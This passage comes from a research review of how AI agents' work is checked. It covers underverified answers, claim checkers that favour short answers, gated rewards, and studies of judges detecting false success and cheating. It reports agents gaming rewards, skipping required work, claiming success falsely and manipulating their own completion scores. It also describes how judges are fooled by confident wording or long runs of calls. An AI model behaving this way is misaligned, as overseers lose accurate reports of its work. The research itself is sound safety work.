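| Tongyi DeepResearch with LiveLedger | 58.9% | 51.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.1% | 76.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b with forced extra turns | 41.3% | 52.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b with LiveLedger | 50.7% | 49.8% |

Even Tongyi DeepResearch, the best of the trained agents, gave underverified answers to more than half of the questions. Answers that were correct but underverified made up 19.1% of all its results, or about a third of its correct answers, and a judge with only the reference answer would have passed them all. With more intensive training, from the weakest to the strongest of three trained agents, premature exits and bare assertions became rarer, but overlooked refutations became more common.

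An agent can leave an answer partly unchecked without being careless. *FORT-Searcher* (2026) points out that an agent can skip some conditions if the others already single out the answer. The agent can't skip contracts in the contract review, because the first 26 contain no information about the clause in contract 27.

Ko and colleagues' remedy, LiveLedger, shows the agent the evidence entries after each step but does not prevent it from answering. With gpt-oss-120b, the share of underverified answers fell by 26.5 percentage points and accuracy rose by 11.6. Premature exits fell from 60% of runs to about a third. The agent also needed fewer turns, apparently because it dropped unsuitable candidates sooner.

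The researchers compared the ledger with making the agent work longer. Whenever the agent tried to answer, they reminded it to check every condition and had it continue, up to three times. Underverified answers fell almost as much as with the ledger, but the agent took about 27 more turns and accuracy rose by only 2.2 points. The extra turns mostly confirmed answers that were already correct. The ledger seems to help because it shows which evidence is missing.

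Part of the fall in underverified answers could be an artefact, because gpt-oss-120b maintained both the ledger shown to the agent and the one used to grade it. The gain in accuracy is more convincing because GPT-5 judged the answers against reference answers. Tongyi DeepResearch hardly benefited, but a smaller model maintained its ledger.

Other researchers have also found that agents answer too early. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) introduced SeekBench, a benchmark that examines the individual steps of search agents. According to *DoGBench* (2026), that paper found that agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of trajectories.

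### Why a strict claim checker can favour short answers

LiveLedger starts from what the question requires. A checker that starts from the claims in the answer can make matters worse, because an answer with fewer claims has fewer that can fail. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, observed this while training a 7-billion-parameter model to search medical literature and answer patients' questions. Apart from a penalty for badly formatted answers, the reward was

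R = b × (1 + φ)

where b, between 0 and 1, mainly measures how well the answer matches a reference. The checker splits the answer into claims and compares each with the retrieved evidence. A supported claim counts +1, an undecided one 0 and a contradicted one −1.5, each multiplied by the checker's confidence, and φ is the average.

Suppose an answer makes four claims with b = 0.4, and the checker is certain that three are supported and one is contradicted. Then φ = (3 − 1.5) / 4 = 0.375 and the reward is 0.55. If the model keeps only its safest supported claim, φ rises to 1 and, with the same b, the reward rises to 0.8. The short answer earns more than the original as long as its b stays above 0.275. Since one fully supported claim already gives the maximum φ, adding more claims cannot raise it.

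With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the researchers had to correct the reward repeatedly.

| Reward | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Strong checker | Average answer length fell from 394 to 130 characters |
| With an added penalty for very short answers | Length recovered to 216 characters, but 98% of answers involved no search |
| With an added bonus for searching | 96.6% of answers involved a search, but length fell back to 141 characters |

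When the researchers then limited the number of steps per question, the model began to evade the checker. They describe a cascade in which each countermeasure exposes the next shortcut. But in a run without countermeasures, answers still became shorter around training step 60 and searches became rarer around step 110, so the countermeasures cannot be the only cause.

A weaker checker, a small classifier trained on clinical text, did not set off the cascade. It judged 54% of claims to be supported, compared with 86% for GPT-4o-mini. The resulting answers were about as close to physicians' reference answers as those from training with GPT-4o-mini (0.600 against 0.591 on a similarity score), and with only one training run per setup, that difference could be noise. A high rate of supported claims does not cause the cascade by itself. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with the same classifier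 did not show the full cascade, even though 85% of its claims passed.

A checklist for the contract review would have the same weakness if its only item were whether the contracts support every statement in the report. A report with one safe sentence about one contract would pass. That report would score 1/40 if the checker divided the number of supported entries by the 40 the task requires, instead of by the number the agent wrote.

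### Correct answers reached by luck

Checking only the final answer avoids rewarding brevity but ignores the steps behind it. An agent that guesses correctly gets the same reward as one that found the evidence, and a single faulty step earns an agent zero, as if it had done nothing right. *StepGap* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a checker that looks for gaps in each step and links every type of gap to a repair. The examples here use the claim that liability under contract 27 is unlimited.

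| Gap | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted claim | The clause limits liability to $1 million | Withdraw the claim |
| Irrelevant evidence | The agent has quoted contract 72 | Search again |
| Missing bridge | The clause refers to an annex that the agent has not opened | Search for the missing link |

During training, the reward is 0.20 for a step without a gap, −0.10 for irrelevant evidence and −0.05 for a missing bridge. The next step receives a further 0.10 for a new search, 0.15 for withdrawing a contradicted claim or −0.15 for ignoring the gap. A correct final answer adds 1.

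The model earns a small bonus of 0.05 for a contradicted claim that the checker detects. When the researchers penalised contradictions instead, the model switched to vaguer claims that were harder to check. The bonus encourages the model to state contradictions openly so that it can withdraw them.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave exactly the right answer 35.4% of the time with this reward and 32.1% with a reward for the final answer alone, over three training runs each. With a reward that only distinguished steps with gaps from steps without them, the model scored 31.0%, so the gain seems to depend on the types. The model's average number of searches rose from 2.5 to 2.8, consistent with it learning to fill gaps before answering. The method did not transfer to a Llama model, whose score fell from 28.1% to 25.4%. The researchers had tuned the size of the rewards on Qwen.

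The evidence that correct answers often rest on luck is weaker. StepGap flagged a gap in 12 of 13 correctly answered questions, a higher rate than for wrongly answered ones (56 of 69). Human annotators found no gap in about 29% of the steps it flagged, so some of the 12 are probably false alarms.

### Steps that add nothing

Rewarding steps can cause the opposite failure, in which an agent does unnecessary work. Under StepGap's reward, five steps without gaps earn as much as a correct answer, so an agent could increase its reward by padding its work. The small rise in searches suggests that this agent did not. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes agents that call tools to satisfy the reward but do not use the results in their reasoning. In the contract review, such an agent would open all 40 files and then rate them from their names.

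*SAAS* (2026) explains that penalising every search equally discourages even the searches an agent needs. Its method penalises all searches on questions the model can answer from memory. On other questions, it penalises only searches beyond the number used in the shortest successful attempt.

Agents also keep working needlessly when they aren't trying to look thorough. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a search tool that returned text about unrelated questions. The agents judged 97–100% of these results useless. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents each stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and chose to answer only one. When the researchers forced it to answer, it got 114 right.

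When researchers told the smaller models how many steps they had, the models answered on the last one. With the limit doubled from eight actions to sixteen, the models answered on the sixteenth, no more accurately than before. The researchers also compared runs at the same step to separate the effect of the evidence from that of the step count. If agents stop because of the evidence, they should stop more often when every result so far has been useless than when an earlier one was useful. None of the four open models did so unaided. Stating a stopping rule in the prompt helped only partly, but software that, after five useless results in a row, blocked every action except answering worked for every model.

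### What a stopping rule would have to measure

A useful stopping rule has to tie each part of the required result to evidence. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, built one for tasks such as looking up values and calculating totals. The agent submits its claims with the tool results they are based on. A program then checks that the claims cover everything the task requires, that each result concerns the right item and date, and that the calculation gives the stated value. If any check fails, the agent has to keep working.

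Liu compared this rule with the stopping logic of an existing agent system and with a language model that read the whole record. Liu tested each one on 66 runs that started from unfinished work and 66 that started from finished work.

| Stopping rule | Unsupported stops, unfinished work | Needless continuation, finished work | Supported completions (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing stopping logic | 40 | 0 | 92 |
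| Language model reads the record | 18 | 21 | 64 |
| Evidence for every claim | 0 | 0 | 97 |

A rule that never lets the agent stop would produce no unsupported stops, so it also matters how often a rule keeps the agent working after the task is finished. Liu's rule took an average of 0.9 more turns per run than the existing logic. The tasks were synthetic, with requirements listed in advance and values that a program could recompute. For the contract review, a program could confirm that every entry cites text from the right contract, but not that "low risk" is the right rating.

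When a research task has no complete list of requirements, as is common, an agent can estimate how much of the relevant information it has found. *SeekerGym* (2026) reports that external calibration, which corrects these estimates against cases with known answers, makes them usable for deciding when to stop.

A stopping rule also needs to cover work that the agent cannot finish. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its 114 correct answers without support from the search tool, so they would all be underverified by Ko and colleagues' standard. It was sensible to stop searching, but such answers should not be presented as verified. If one of 40 contract files will not open, the agent should be able to stop with 39 entries and name the missing one, and that report should score higher on the checklist than a report with a guessed fortieth entry.

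## How well judges detect unfinished work

Rewarding an agent on a checklist for reporting a contract it could not open works only if the judge also catches agents that skip contracts without saying so. That depends on what the judge is shown, what it is asked, and whether the skipped work leaves a trace.

### What the judge sees

| The judge sees | In the contract review, it can find | It cannot find |
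|---|---|---|
| The final message or report | Missing entries, contradictions, an admission that some files remain unread | Whether the agent opened a particular contract |
| The full trajectory | Which files the agent opened, and whether its claims match what the tools returned | A clause on a page that the agent never opened |
| Tool calls and results only | The same actions, without the agent's account of them | What the agent told the department |
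| The environment itself | The clause on page 31 of contract 27 | Whether the agent read that clause or guessed the right rating |

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured how much seeing the steps helps a judge. A scripted agent handled every request correctly in a simulated customer-support desk. Mohammadi then changed one step in copies of these runs, which gave 300 faulty runs to compare with 100 correct ones. In 200 of the faulty runs, the final reply did not change. For example, the agent issued the right refund but skipped the required eligibility check.

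A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these 200 faults, depending on the type. It couldn't distinguish them from the matching correct runs, which it flagged just as often because the text it received was identical. When the same 14-billion-parameter model saw every step and was instructed to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

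Even when the judge could see the steps, it often failed to check the reply against them. In another 50 runs, Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to the reply. The step-checking judge caught one promise all eight times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. One reply claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. The judge found all six steps correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 92%.

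The instruction also affected detection. For faults that left the reply unchanged, the difference between the model's flag rates on faulty and correct runs fell from 100 to 69 percentage points when the model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply.

The step-checking judge caught early stops more often when Mohammadi planted them than when they arose naturally. It flagged 44 of the 50 planted ones. When a language model replaced the scripted agent, 13 of 60 runs failed, all because the model stopped too early, and the judge flagged only six of them. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written an answer that sounded as if the problem were resolved. Tests with planted faults may therefore make judges look better than they are, though 13 cases is a small sample and the same small model served as both agent and judge.

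The agent's commentary can help a judge or mislead it. In *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a collection of runs in which agents cheated on computer tasks, GPT-5.4 caught 82% of the cheating at a threshold that flagged 5% of legitimate runs. Without the agents' commentary, it caught 44%. The legitimate runs apparently kept their commentary in both tests, so part of the drop may come from the difference in format between legitimate and cheating runs.

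Giving a judge access to the environment can improve its verdicts. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that only read a trajectory with judges that could also search the web, query the database or operate the office software in its final state. It scored them on 516 trajectories by F1, which falls both when a judge passes failed work and when it rejects good work. Access raised GPT-5-mini from 59.0 to 72.4 out of 100 and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3. GPT-5-mini gained 31 points on slide presentations but less than 2 on one type of database task. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 by reading alone, so access helped GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 about as much as switching to a stronger model would have.

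### False success in two benchmarks

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) is the most detailed test of how well judges detect false success. It uses two existing benchmarks in which a program checks whether the agent completed the task, so the labels do not depend on a judge.

The larger one is τ²-Bench, with 9,876 recorded customer-service conversations from eight model families. A program compared the final state of each environment with the state the task required and found 1,730 failures. Advani sorted the failures by searching the agent's last message for fixed phrases. Messages with a phrase such as "has been processed" counted as false successes, and those with a phrase such as "I'm unable to" counted as honest failures. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases.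 A human check of 200 labels confirmed 91.5% of them.

In AppWorld, agents write code to operate simulated email, shopping, payment and other apps, and programmed tests check the resulting data. At the end, an agent records "success" or "fail" in a database, so Advani could compare the agent's claim with the outcome without interpreting any prose. Two of the four agent designs never recorded "fail". Advani excluded those designs and any runs that recorded no status, which left 1,879 failed runs.

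False successes made up 45–48% of failures in the airline and retail domains of τ²-Bench, 3% in its telecoms domain and 75.8% in the AppWorld sample. Across models, the rate in τ²-Bench ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Although Qwen3-Max-Thinking is a reasoning model, its reasoning tended to consist of arguments that an action must have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

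In the telecoms domain, the simulated customer can check the state independently, which may discourage or correct false claims. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because telecoms was the only such domain, had 15 false successes, and differs from the others in other ways. The AppWorld figure comes from a selected set of runs by older models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, so it does not estimate how often agents in general falsely claim success.

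### How the judges did

Advani gave five judge models false and genuine successes from τ²-Bench and measured AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the average and the best result for each kind of input. Only three of the judges received the task specification.

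| What the judge received | Average AUROC | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Full trajectory | 0.529 | 0.576 |
| Full trajectory and a checklist | 0.529 | 0.576 |
| Full trajectory, with instructions to go turn by turn | 0.519 | 0.590 |
| Trajectory without the agent's last message | 0.560 | 0.640 |
| User requests, tool calls and tool results only | 0.545 | 0.605 |
| Full trajectory and the task specification | 0.563 | 0.632 |

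No combination exceeded 0.65, and the checklist left the average unchanged. However, this was a weak version of checklist grading, because the checklist had the same five general questions for every task, such as whether the tool results indicated success, and the judge still gave one overall verdict.

The task specification is closer to a task-specific checklist, since it lists the expected actions and the evaluation criteria. Giving it to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best judge, raised that judge's score from 0.576 to 0.632. Removing the agent's last message raised its score slightly more.

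Simple classifiers did much better. Advani trained them on the words and word pairs in the agents' closing messages and tested them on tasks not seen in training. Their AUROC was about 0.83, and 0.95 on AppWorld, where they used the sequence of app calls.

These classifiers are specialised to the domain they were trained on. One trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, reached only about 0.69, though 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised this to 0.79–0.83. A classifier that relies on wording would also be a poor training reward, because a policy can change its wording more easily than its work.

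Advani also reports that the classifier found 72% of false successes when it flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, while the best judge found 13%. This comparison is misleading because the published precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of conversations in the classifier's test but about 45% in the judge's test. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of conversations in its test could have found only about 22% of the false successes. The AUROC scores do not have this problem because they do not depend on how common false successes are.

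### Why the judges missed them

Advani's explanation is that judges take confident closing language as a sign of completion. Regardless of the actual outcome, three of the judges rated failure as 0.27 to 0.36 points less likely, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent used phrases of completion than when it admitted failure. In a small experiment that changed only the closing message, two judges each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases, so wording alone affected some verdicts but not most.

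In AppWorld, where agents write no closing message, Advani attributes the errors to the number of actions. A long series of calls looks like work, even if every call only reads data and the task required the agent to change something. In the contract review, an agent could give a similar impression by searching the folder 50 times and opening few of the files.

The AppWorld scores are weaker evidence than they seem. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed the task, but it had not done so in any of the 200 test runs, which were all either false successes or honest failures. A perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored 0.5, so the best judge's 0.54 does not show that it failed. That score is also not comparable with the classifiers' 0.95, because Advani had trained the classifiers to tell the two groups apart. Scores well below 0.5 are more informative. Claude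 Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.27 with a checklist, meaning it usually considered a false success more complete than an honest failure.

The labels for τ²-Bench also put the judges at a disadvantage. A failure counted as a false success only if its last message sounded like success, whereas a genuine success could end in any words. This helps a classifier that has learned the difference in wording and hurts a judge that trusts confident wording. Advani found that the classifier worked almost as well without the last message, so the labels do not explain its whole advantage.

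The five judge models were also old when the study appeared in June 2026: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. FaithDetector, which uses the much newer GPT-6 Astra, did far better on coding agents' reports, but it also had a list of errors to look for, so the newer model may not be the only reason.

### Newer judges and longer records

More recent judges still make many errors on long tasks. Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHorizon*, had people write pairs of closely related instructions and record themselves carrying out each one on a computer. The researchers then swapped the instructions within a pair, so each recording showed competent, finished work that did not meet the request. In one case, the instruction for a logo called for a triangle, but the recording showed someone drawing a pentagon, then colouring and exporting it correctly. The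 median recording had 121 steps.

On the 528 hardest cases, the best judge was GPT-5.5 with tools for inspecting the record. It accepted 71.8% of the correct recordings and rejected 90.0% of the mismatched ones, for a balanced accuracy of 80.9%. When it received the whole record at once, it scored 68.6%. Tools help only if the judge looks up the right evidence, and the open model Qwen 3.6 27B scored lower with them (70.4%) than without them (77.6%).

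The same Qwen model called 98.9% of the recordings successful when it did not see the instruction, as one would expect, since every recording shows completed work. A judge therefore cannot recognise these failures from signs of completion and has to compare the details with the request. The benchmark contains no abandoned work, so it tests whether judges notice wrong results but not missing ones.

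In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) covered more kinds of failure by planting known faults in the work of research agents. They took real trajectories and reports and had a language model introduce a single fault, leaving the rest unchanged. Two annotators checked that each edited version contained the intended fault and that the original did not. The benchmark, REFLECT, has 472 pairs of original and edited versions, with 17 types of fault.

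| Part of the work | Examples of planted faults | Pairs | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Ignoring relevant evidence, inventing a source, repeating the same search | 140 | 45.7% |
| Tool use | Choosing the wrong tool, dropping a condition from a search, citing a source that does not support the claim | 132 | 54.5% |
| Final report | Covering only part of the question, stating a conclusion without evidence, inventing facts | 200 | 47.5% |

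Each judge rated the original and the edited version separately and succeeded only if it scored the original higher, so ties counted as misses. A judge that never noticed the faults could therefore score close to zero. A result below 50% mostly means that the judge often gave sound and faulty work the same score, not that it did worse than guessing. The 14 judges included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Several were good at noticing when the agent chose the wrong tool (GPT-5.4 caught ten of eleven cases), but none caught more than 52% of the claims that the retrieved sources did not support.

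Judges detected more reasoning faults when they rated a single step together with the steps before it, instead of the whole trajectory. GPT-5.4's detection rate rose from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 24.1% to 55.4%. Part of this gain probably comes from directing the judge to the step that contains the fault. In real use, a judge would have to rate every step, and these figures do not measure how many sound steps it would reject. Judging the whole trajectory worked better for faults that are visible only in context, such as when an agent summarises its results without noticing what is still missing.

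Rubrics had mixed effects in REFLECT. On final reports, rating several qualities separately worked better than giving one overall rating for all four models in this comparison, by up to 33.7 percentage points. On reasoning faults, the rubric raised GPT-5.4's detection rate by 14.2 points when the model read the whole trajectory, but lowered Qwen3-32B's by 12.9 points when that model rated single steps. The researchers suggest that weaker judges struggle to handle long trajectories and several criteria together. These rubrics rated general qualities such as coherence on a scale from 1 to 5, so the results are weaker evidence about yes-or-no items written for a particular task.

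Each planted fault is small, and a judge might notice 31 unread contracts more easily than one altered citation. But a planted fault may clash with the text around it, whereas an agent that skips work usually writes a report that fits what it did.

### Why cheating in short programs is easier to catch

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about judges. They gave coding agents 154 hard problems from programming contests, in an environment where the agents could easily pass the tests without solving the problem. Each judge saw only the problem statement and the final program. On the 145 problems with a clear specification, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors. GPT-5 missed no cheating and raised one false alarm.

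The result rests on very few cases. The researchers counted 12 instances of cheating in 308 submissions by two agents, and only four of these were on the clear problems. People reviewed the submissions that a judge or an automatic check had flagged and spot-checked some of the others, so they could have missed cheating that nothing had flagged. On the nine ambiguous problems, where the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the specification, every judge missed at least two cases, but the researchers consider many of the disputed verdicts on these problems debatable.

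Even so, the task is easier for a judge than detecting false success, mainly because the evidence is in the material it reads. A program that cheats contains the cheating code, whereas a refund that the agent never issued leaves no trace, so the judge has to determine that a refund was due and detect that it is missing. Mohammadi's experiment provides the best support for this explanation, because it used one model and changed what information the model was given.

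Contest programs are also short, and they come without a confident message about how well the work went. Gabor and colleagues expect judges to do worse on larger codebases with more complex goals, and cite another benchmark where judges did. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested judges on 517 coding trajectories covering 54 categories of cheating. The best judge, GPT-5.2, detected 45% of the cheating when it judged trajectories one at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Comparison probably helps because it shows the judge what ordinary work on the task looks like.

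The ambiguous problems show that a clear specification also matters. The question "Does this program solve the stated problem?" is less open to interpretation than "Did the agent review the contracts?" No study has varied length, clarity and confident wording one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

Judges also have to tell shortcuts from honest failures, because both can leave a score higher than the work deserves. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, tested this on a small bookkeeping task in which an agent could manipulate its own completion score. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught nine of 14 manipulation attempts and wrongly flagged one of 35 honest failures. An 8-billion-parameter judge caught four attempts with one set of instructions and 13 with another, but with the second set it also flagged 20 honest failures. A program with two fixed rules caught all 14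 attempts and flagged one honest failure.

Those rules covered only known forms of manipulation. When Kezendirane introduced a new form that neither the rules nor the judge's instructions mentioned, Gemini usually described the agent's action correctly but flagged none of 25 cases. It did no better with instructions that defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress. For the known forms, Gemini caught nine attempts when given a summary of what each action had changed, and 11 with the same instructions but no summary.

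A judge might likewise notice that an agent opened nine of 40 contracts and still pass item 2, because every entry has a rating and a reason. To prevent this, the item's pass condition would have to state that an entry for an unopened contract fails.

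## Scores that count only when earlier conditions are met

If every entry for an unopened contract failed, the superficial review would lose the points for item 2 but still get points for covering termination terms and ordering its recommendations. A *gated reward* removes those points too, because lesser rewards count only if a more important condition holds, such as the agent having opened all 40 contracts. CM2's prerequisites and strict items are gates within a checklist. Other researchers apply the same rule to the whole reward.

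### Gated Reward Accumulation

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, introduced Gated Reward Accumulation to train coding agents. The designer ranks the rewards by priority and sets a threshold for the more important ones. If reward j has a higher priority than reward i, then

reward i counts as 0 if reward j is below its threshold; otherwise it counts in full.

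(The published formula also closes the gate when reward j exactly equals its threshold, but the researchers' description and one of their experiments treat that case as a pass.)

The outcome has top priority, with a threshold of 0. An attempt gets −2 if the agent never submits, −1 if it submits without changing the program, 0 if its change fails the tests and 10 if the change passes. Each step can also earn up to 0.4 for a correctly formatted action, a tool call that runs without error and a suitable choice of tool. An attempt has at most 15 steps.

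Compare two attempts that both fail to fix the bug.

| Attempt | Step rewards | Outcome | Plain sum | Gated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches the files for 15 steps and submits nothing | 6.0 | −2 | 4.0 | −2 |
| Changes the program and submits after 5 steps, but fails the tests | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A successful fix would score higher than both, but a weak model almost never produces one, so training mostly depends on comparisons between failed attempts like these. Plain addition gives the higher score to the agent that never submits, and gating reverses the order. Gating still rewards delay, since an agent that submits the same useless change at step 15 instead of step 5 can earn 6.0.

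Sun and colleagues tested both rules on a 3-billion-parameter model that had first been trained to imitate about 3,000 trajectories from a stronger model. The table shows the smaller model's results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software.

| Training | Submitted | Submitted with a change | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 47.6% | 19.6% | 0.2% |
| Plain addition, 100 steps | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
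| Gated, 75 steps | 93.8% | 22.4% | 0.2% |
| Gated, 100 steps | 80.6% | 17.2% | 0.2% |

When the rewards were simply added together, the total rose while the outcome reward fell. The agent learned to repeat file searches until it ran out of steps. Gating prevented this collapse but did not teach the model to fix bugs. After 75 training steps, about 71% of attempts ended in a submission with no change to the program, up from 28% before training. Most of the gain in submissions therefore came from the agent learning to submit an unchanged program for a reward of −1 instead of receiving −2.

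The researchers also varied the threshold for counting step rewards. When step rewards always counted, both submissions and changes eventually fell to zero. When they counted only for solved tasks, the agent improved more slowly than when they counted for any submission. Step rewards evidently helped as long as the agent could not earn reward from them alone.

### Rewarding good searches only when the answer is right

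A correct answer is a stricter condition than a submission. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, used it to train a judge that compares two long answers and can look up evidence in Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature before it chooses. The judge is the policy here, and its reward is

R = C + 0.5 × T if C = 1, and R = 0 if C = 0

where C is 1 if the judge picks the better answer, and T rewards it for choosing the right tools.

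When Hu and colleagues rewarded only the verdict, the model stopped using the tools and answered directly, and its performance dropped. When they added the tool reward regardless of the verdict, the model searched far too much, because suitable searches earned reward even if the verdict was wrong. The gated reward avoided both problems. It gives nothing for a wrong verdict, 1 for a correct guess without a search, and more for a correct verdict after good searches. Doubling the weight of the tool reward made no statistically significant difference. The comparison rests mainly on training curves, so it is better evidence of how the model searched than of how much accuracy the gate added.

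*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a similar problem with a 4-billion-parameter search agent. Its reward was based on F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the answer's words match a reference answer. At first, Verma summed F1, a bonus for basing the answer on retrieved text, and penalties for the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. By about step 1,000, the training score had climbed to around 0.50, while the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The run collapsed around step 1,302. Verma suspected that answers were being cut off and doubled the maximum length, but the collapse recurred.

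The revised reward was

R = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × B

where B is the sum of the behaviour rewards and penalties, and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 to 0.73 as F1 goes from 0 to 1. The multiplier on B is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at F1 = 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect match. Suppose one answer is wrong but the agent behaved impeccably (F1 = 0, B = 0.7), and another is half right after clumsy searching (F1 = 0.5, B = 0.1). The plain sum gives them 0.7 and 0.6. The gated reward gives them 0 and 0.53.

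Verma reports that the hacking stopped, but the later comparison runs support a slightly weaker claim. Training without the gate did not collapse but gave worse results, and a gate with fixed weights did worst of the variants tested. The exact size of the fall in accuracy is also uncertain, because early evaluations in the project used only about 36 questions per dataset.

The practical advantage of a smooth gate is that a half-right answer gets some credit for good behaviour. Verma prefers a smooth gate because it keeps the reward differentiable, but reinforcement learning of this kind does not differentiate through the reward.

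Rewarding only the answer had opposite effects in the two projects. Hu and colleagues' judge stopped searching, while Verma's agent flooded the search tool with queries and then collapsed. This is possibly because the judge chose between two answers and could be right half the time by guessing, whereas the search agent had to produce a particular fact, and another search occasionally helped. An outcome reward alone doesn't directly reward or penalize searching, so the amount of searching can rise or fall.

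### When the gate almost never opens

Verma warns that gating works only if the policy already succeeds sometimes. If nearly every answer has an F1 of about 0, the gate blocks nearly all the behaviour rewards and the policy has nothing to learn from.

On hard problems, every attempt in a group often fails, so a correctness reward cannot rank the attempts. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) measured how often this happens. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, every attempt failed on 45.6% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, and on 82.9% of a harder set. After one pass through the training data, the shares were still 39.9% and 78.2%. A 7-billion-parameter model did little better.

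Agrawal and colleagues' remedy is to have a second model score each reasoning step, but only in groups where every attempt failed. In groups with both successes and failures, attempts are judged only on correctness. They report average accuracy gains of about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one across six benchmarks. However, the step scores matched actual correctness less well on harder problems, which are where the method relies on them.

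Verma's remedies include imitation training before reinforcement learning, partial credit, and easier tasks at the start. For long tasks such as filling in web forms, Verma also advises sorting the rewards into three groups:

| Reward | When it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Format and safety | Always | A penalty for an unsafe action or an endless loop |
| Verified progress | When a check of the environment confirms it | The right values are in the form |
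| Efficiency and style | When the task succeeds or progress is confirmed | Fewer steps |

The first group corrects a side effect of the search agent's formula. When F1 = 0, the gate cancels penalties as well as rewards, so an agent with a wrong answer receives no penalty for 50 repeated searches. *StructReward* (2026), a reward for reasoning about images and text, likewise leaves a small format reward outside its gate. A correct answer earns 0.25. Matching the reference reasoning steps can add 0.75 or slightly more, but only if the answer is correct.

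Another way to keep some signal is to loosen the gate, so that a wrong answer with good reasoning earns a little credit. *H²R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) compares this with the alternatives on multi-part mathematics problems. Under its strict gate, a wrong answer scores 0 and a right one scores between 0.6 and 1, depending on how a language model rates its reasoning.

| Rule for wrong answers | Problems solved | Wrong answers with a high reasoning score |
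|---|---|---|
| No reward (closed gate) | 45.65% | 0% |
| Reduced reward | 41.30% | 18.7% |
| Full reasoning reward (no gate) | 39.13% | 34.2% |

The ranking favours the closed gate, but the evidence is weak. Training used 105 of the 151 problems, so the scores correspond to 21, 19 and 18 of the remaining 46. The 0% may also result from the rule, which discards the reasoning score of every wrong answer. Without a gate, the judge gave about a third of the wrong answers a good score for their reasoning, and this figure is more informative than the 0%.

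### Corrupt success in evaluation

In training, the gate usually lets an agent earn reward for its method only if its result is right. An evaluation can reverse this, so that a right result doesn't count if the agent reached it improperly. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call such a result a *corrupt success*. Their procedure-aware evaluation measures an agent along four axes: whether it completed the task, how efficiently it worked, how well it served the user, and whether it followed the rules and told the truth. The gate consists of six conditions from the last two axes.

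| Condition | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| Policy compliance | Cancelling a booking that the rules do not allow the agent to cancel |
| Policy faithfulness | Telling the customer about a rule that does not exist |
| Execution consistency | Claiming to have changed an address without calling the tool |
| Data faithfulness | Inventing a price or a confirmation number |
| Intent adherence | Ignoring a preference the customer has stated |
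| Question fulfilment | Leaving a direct question unanswered |

Each condition is 1 or 0, and

gated success = task success × the product of the six conditions

so a single violation turns a success into a failure. Cao and colleagues applied this to three agents on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, with four attempts per task. GPT-5 judged the six conditions from the full record, the company's policy and the expected solution.

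| Agent | Domain | Success | Gated success | Success in all four attempts | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 18% | 2% |

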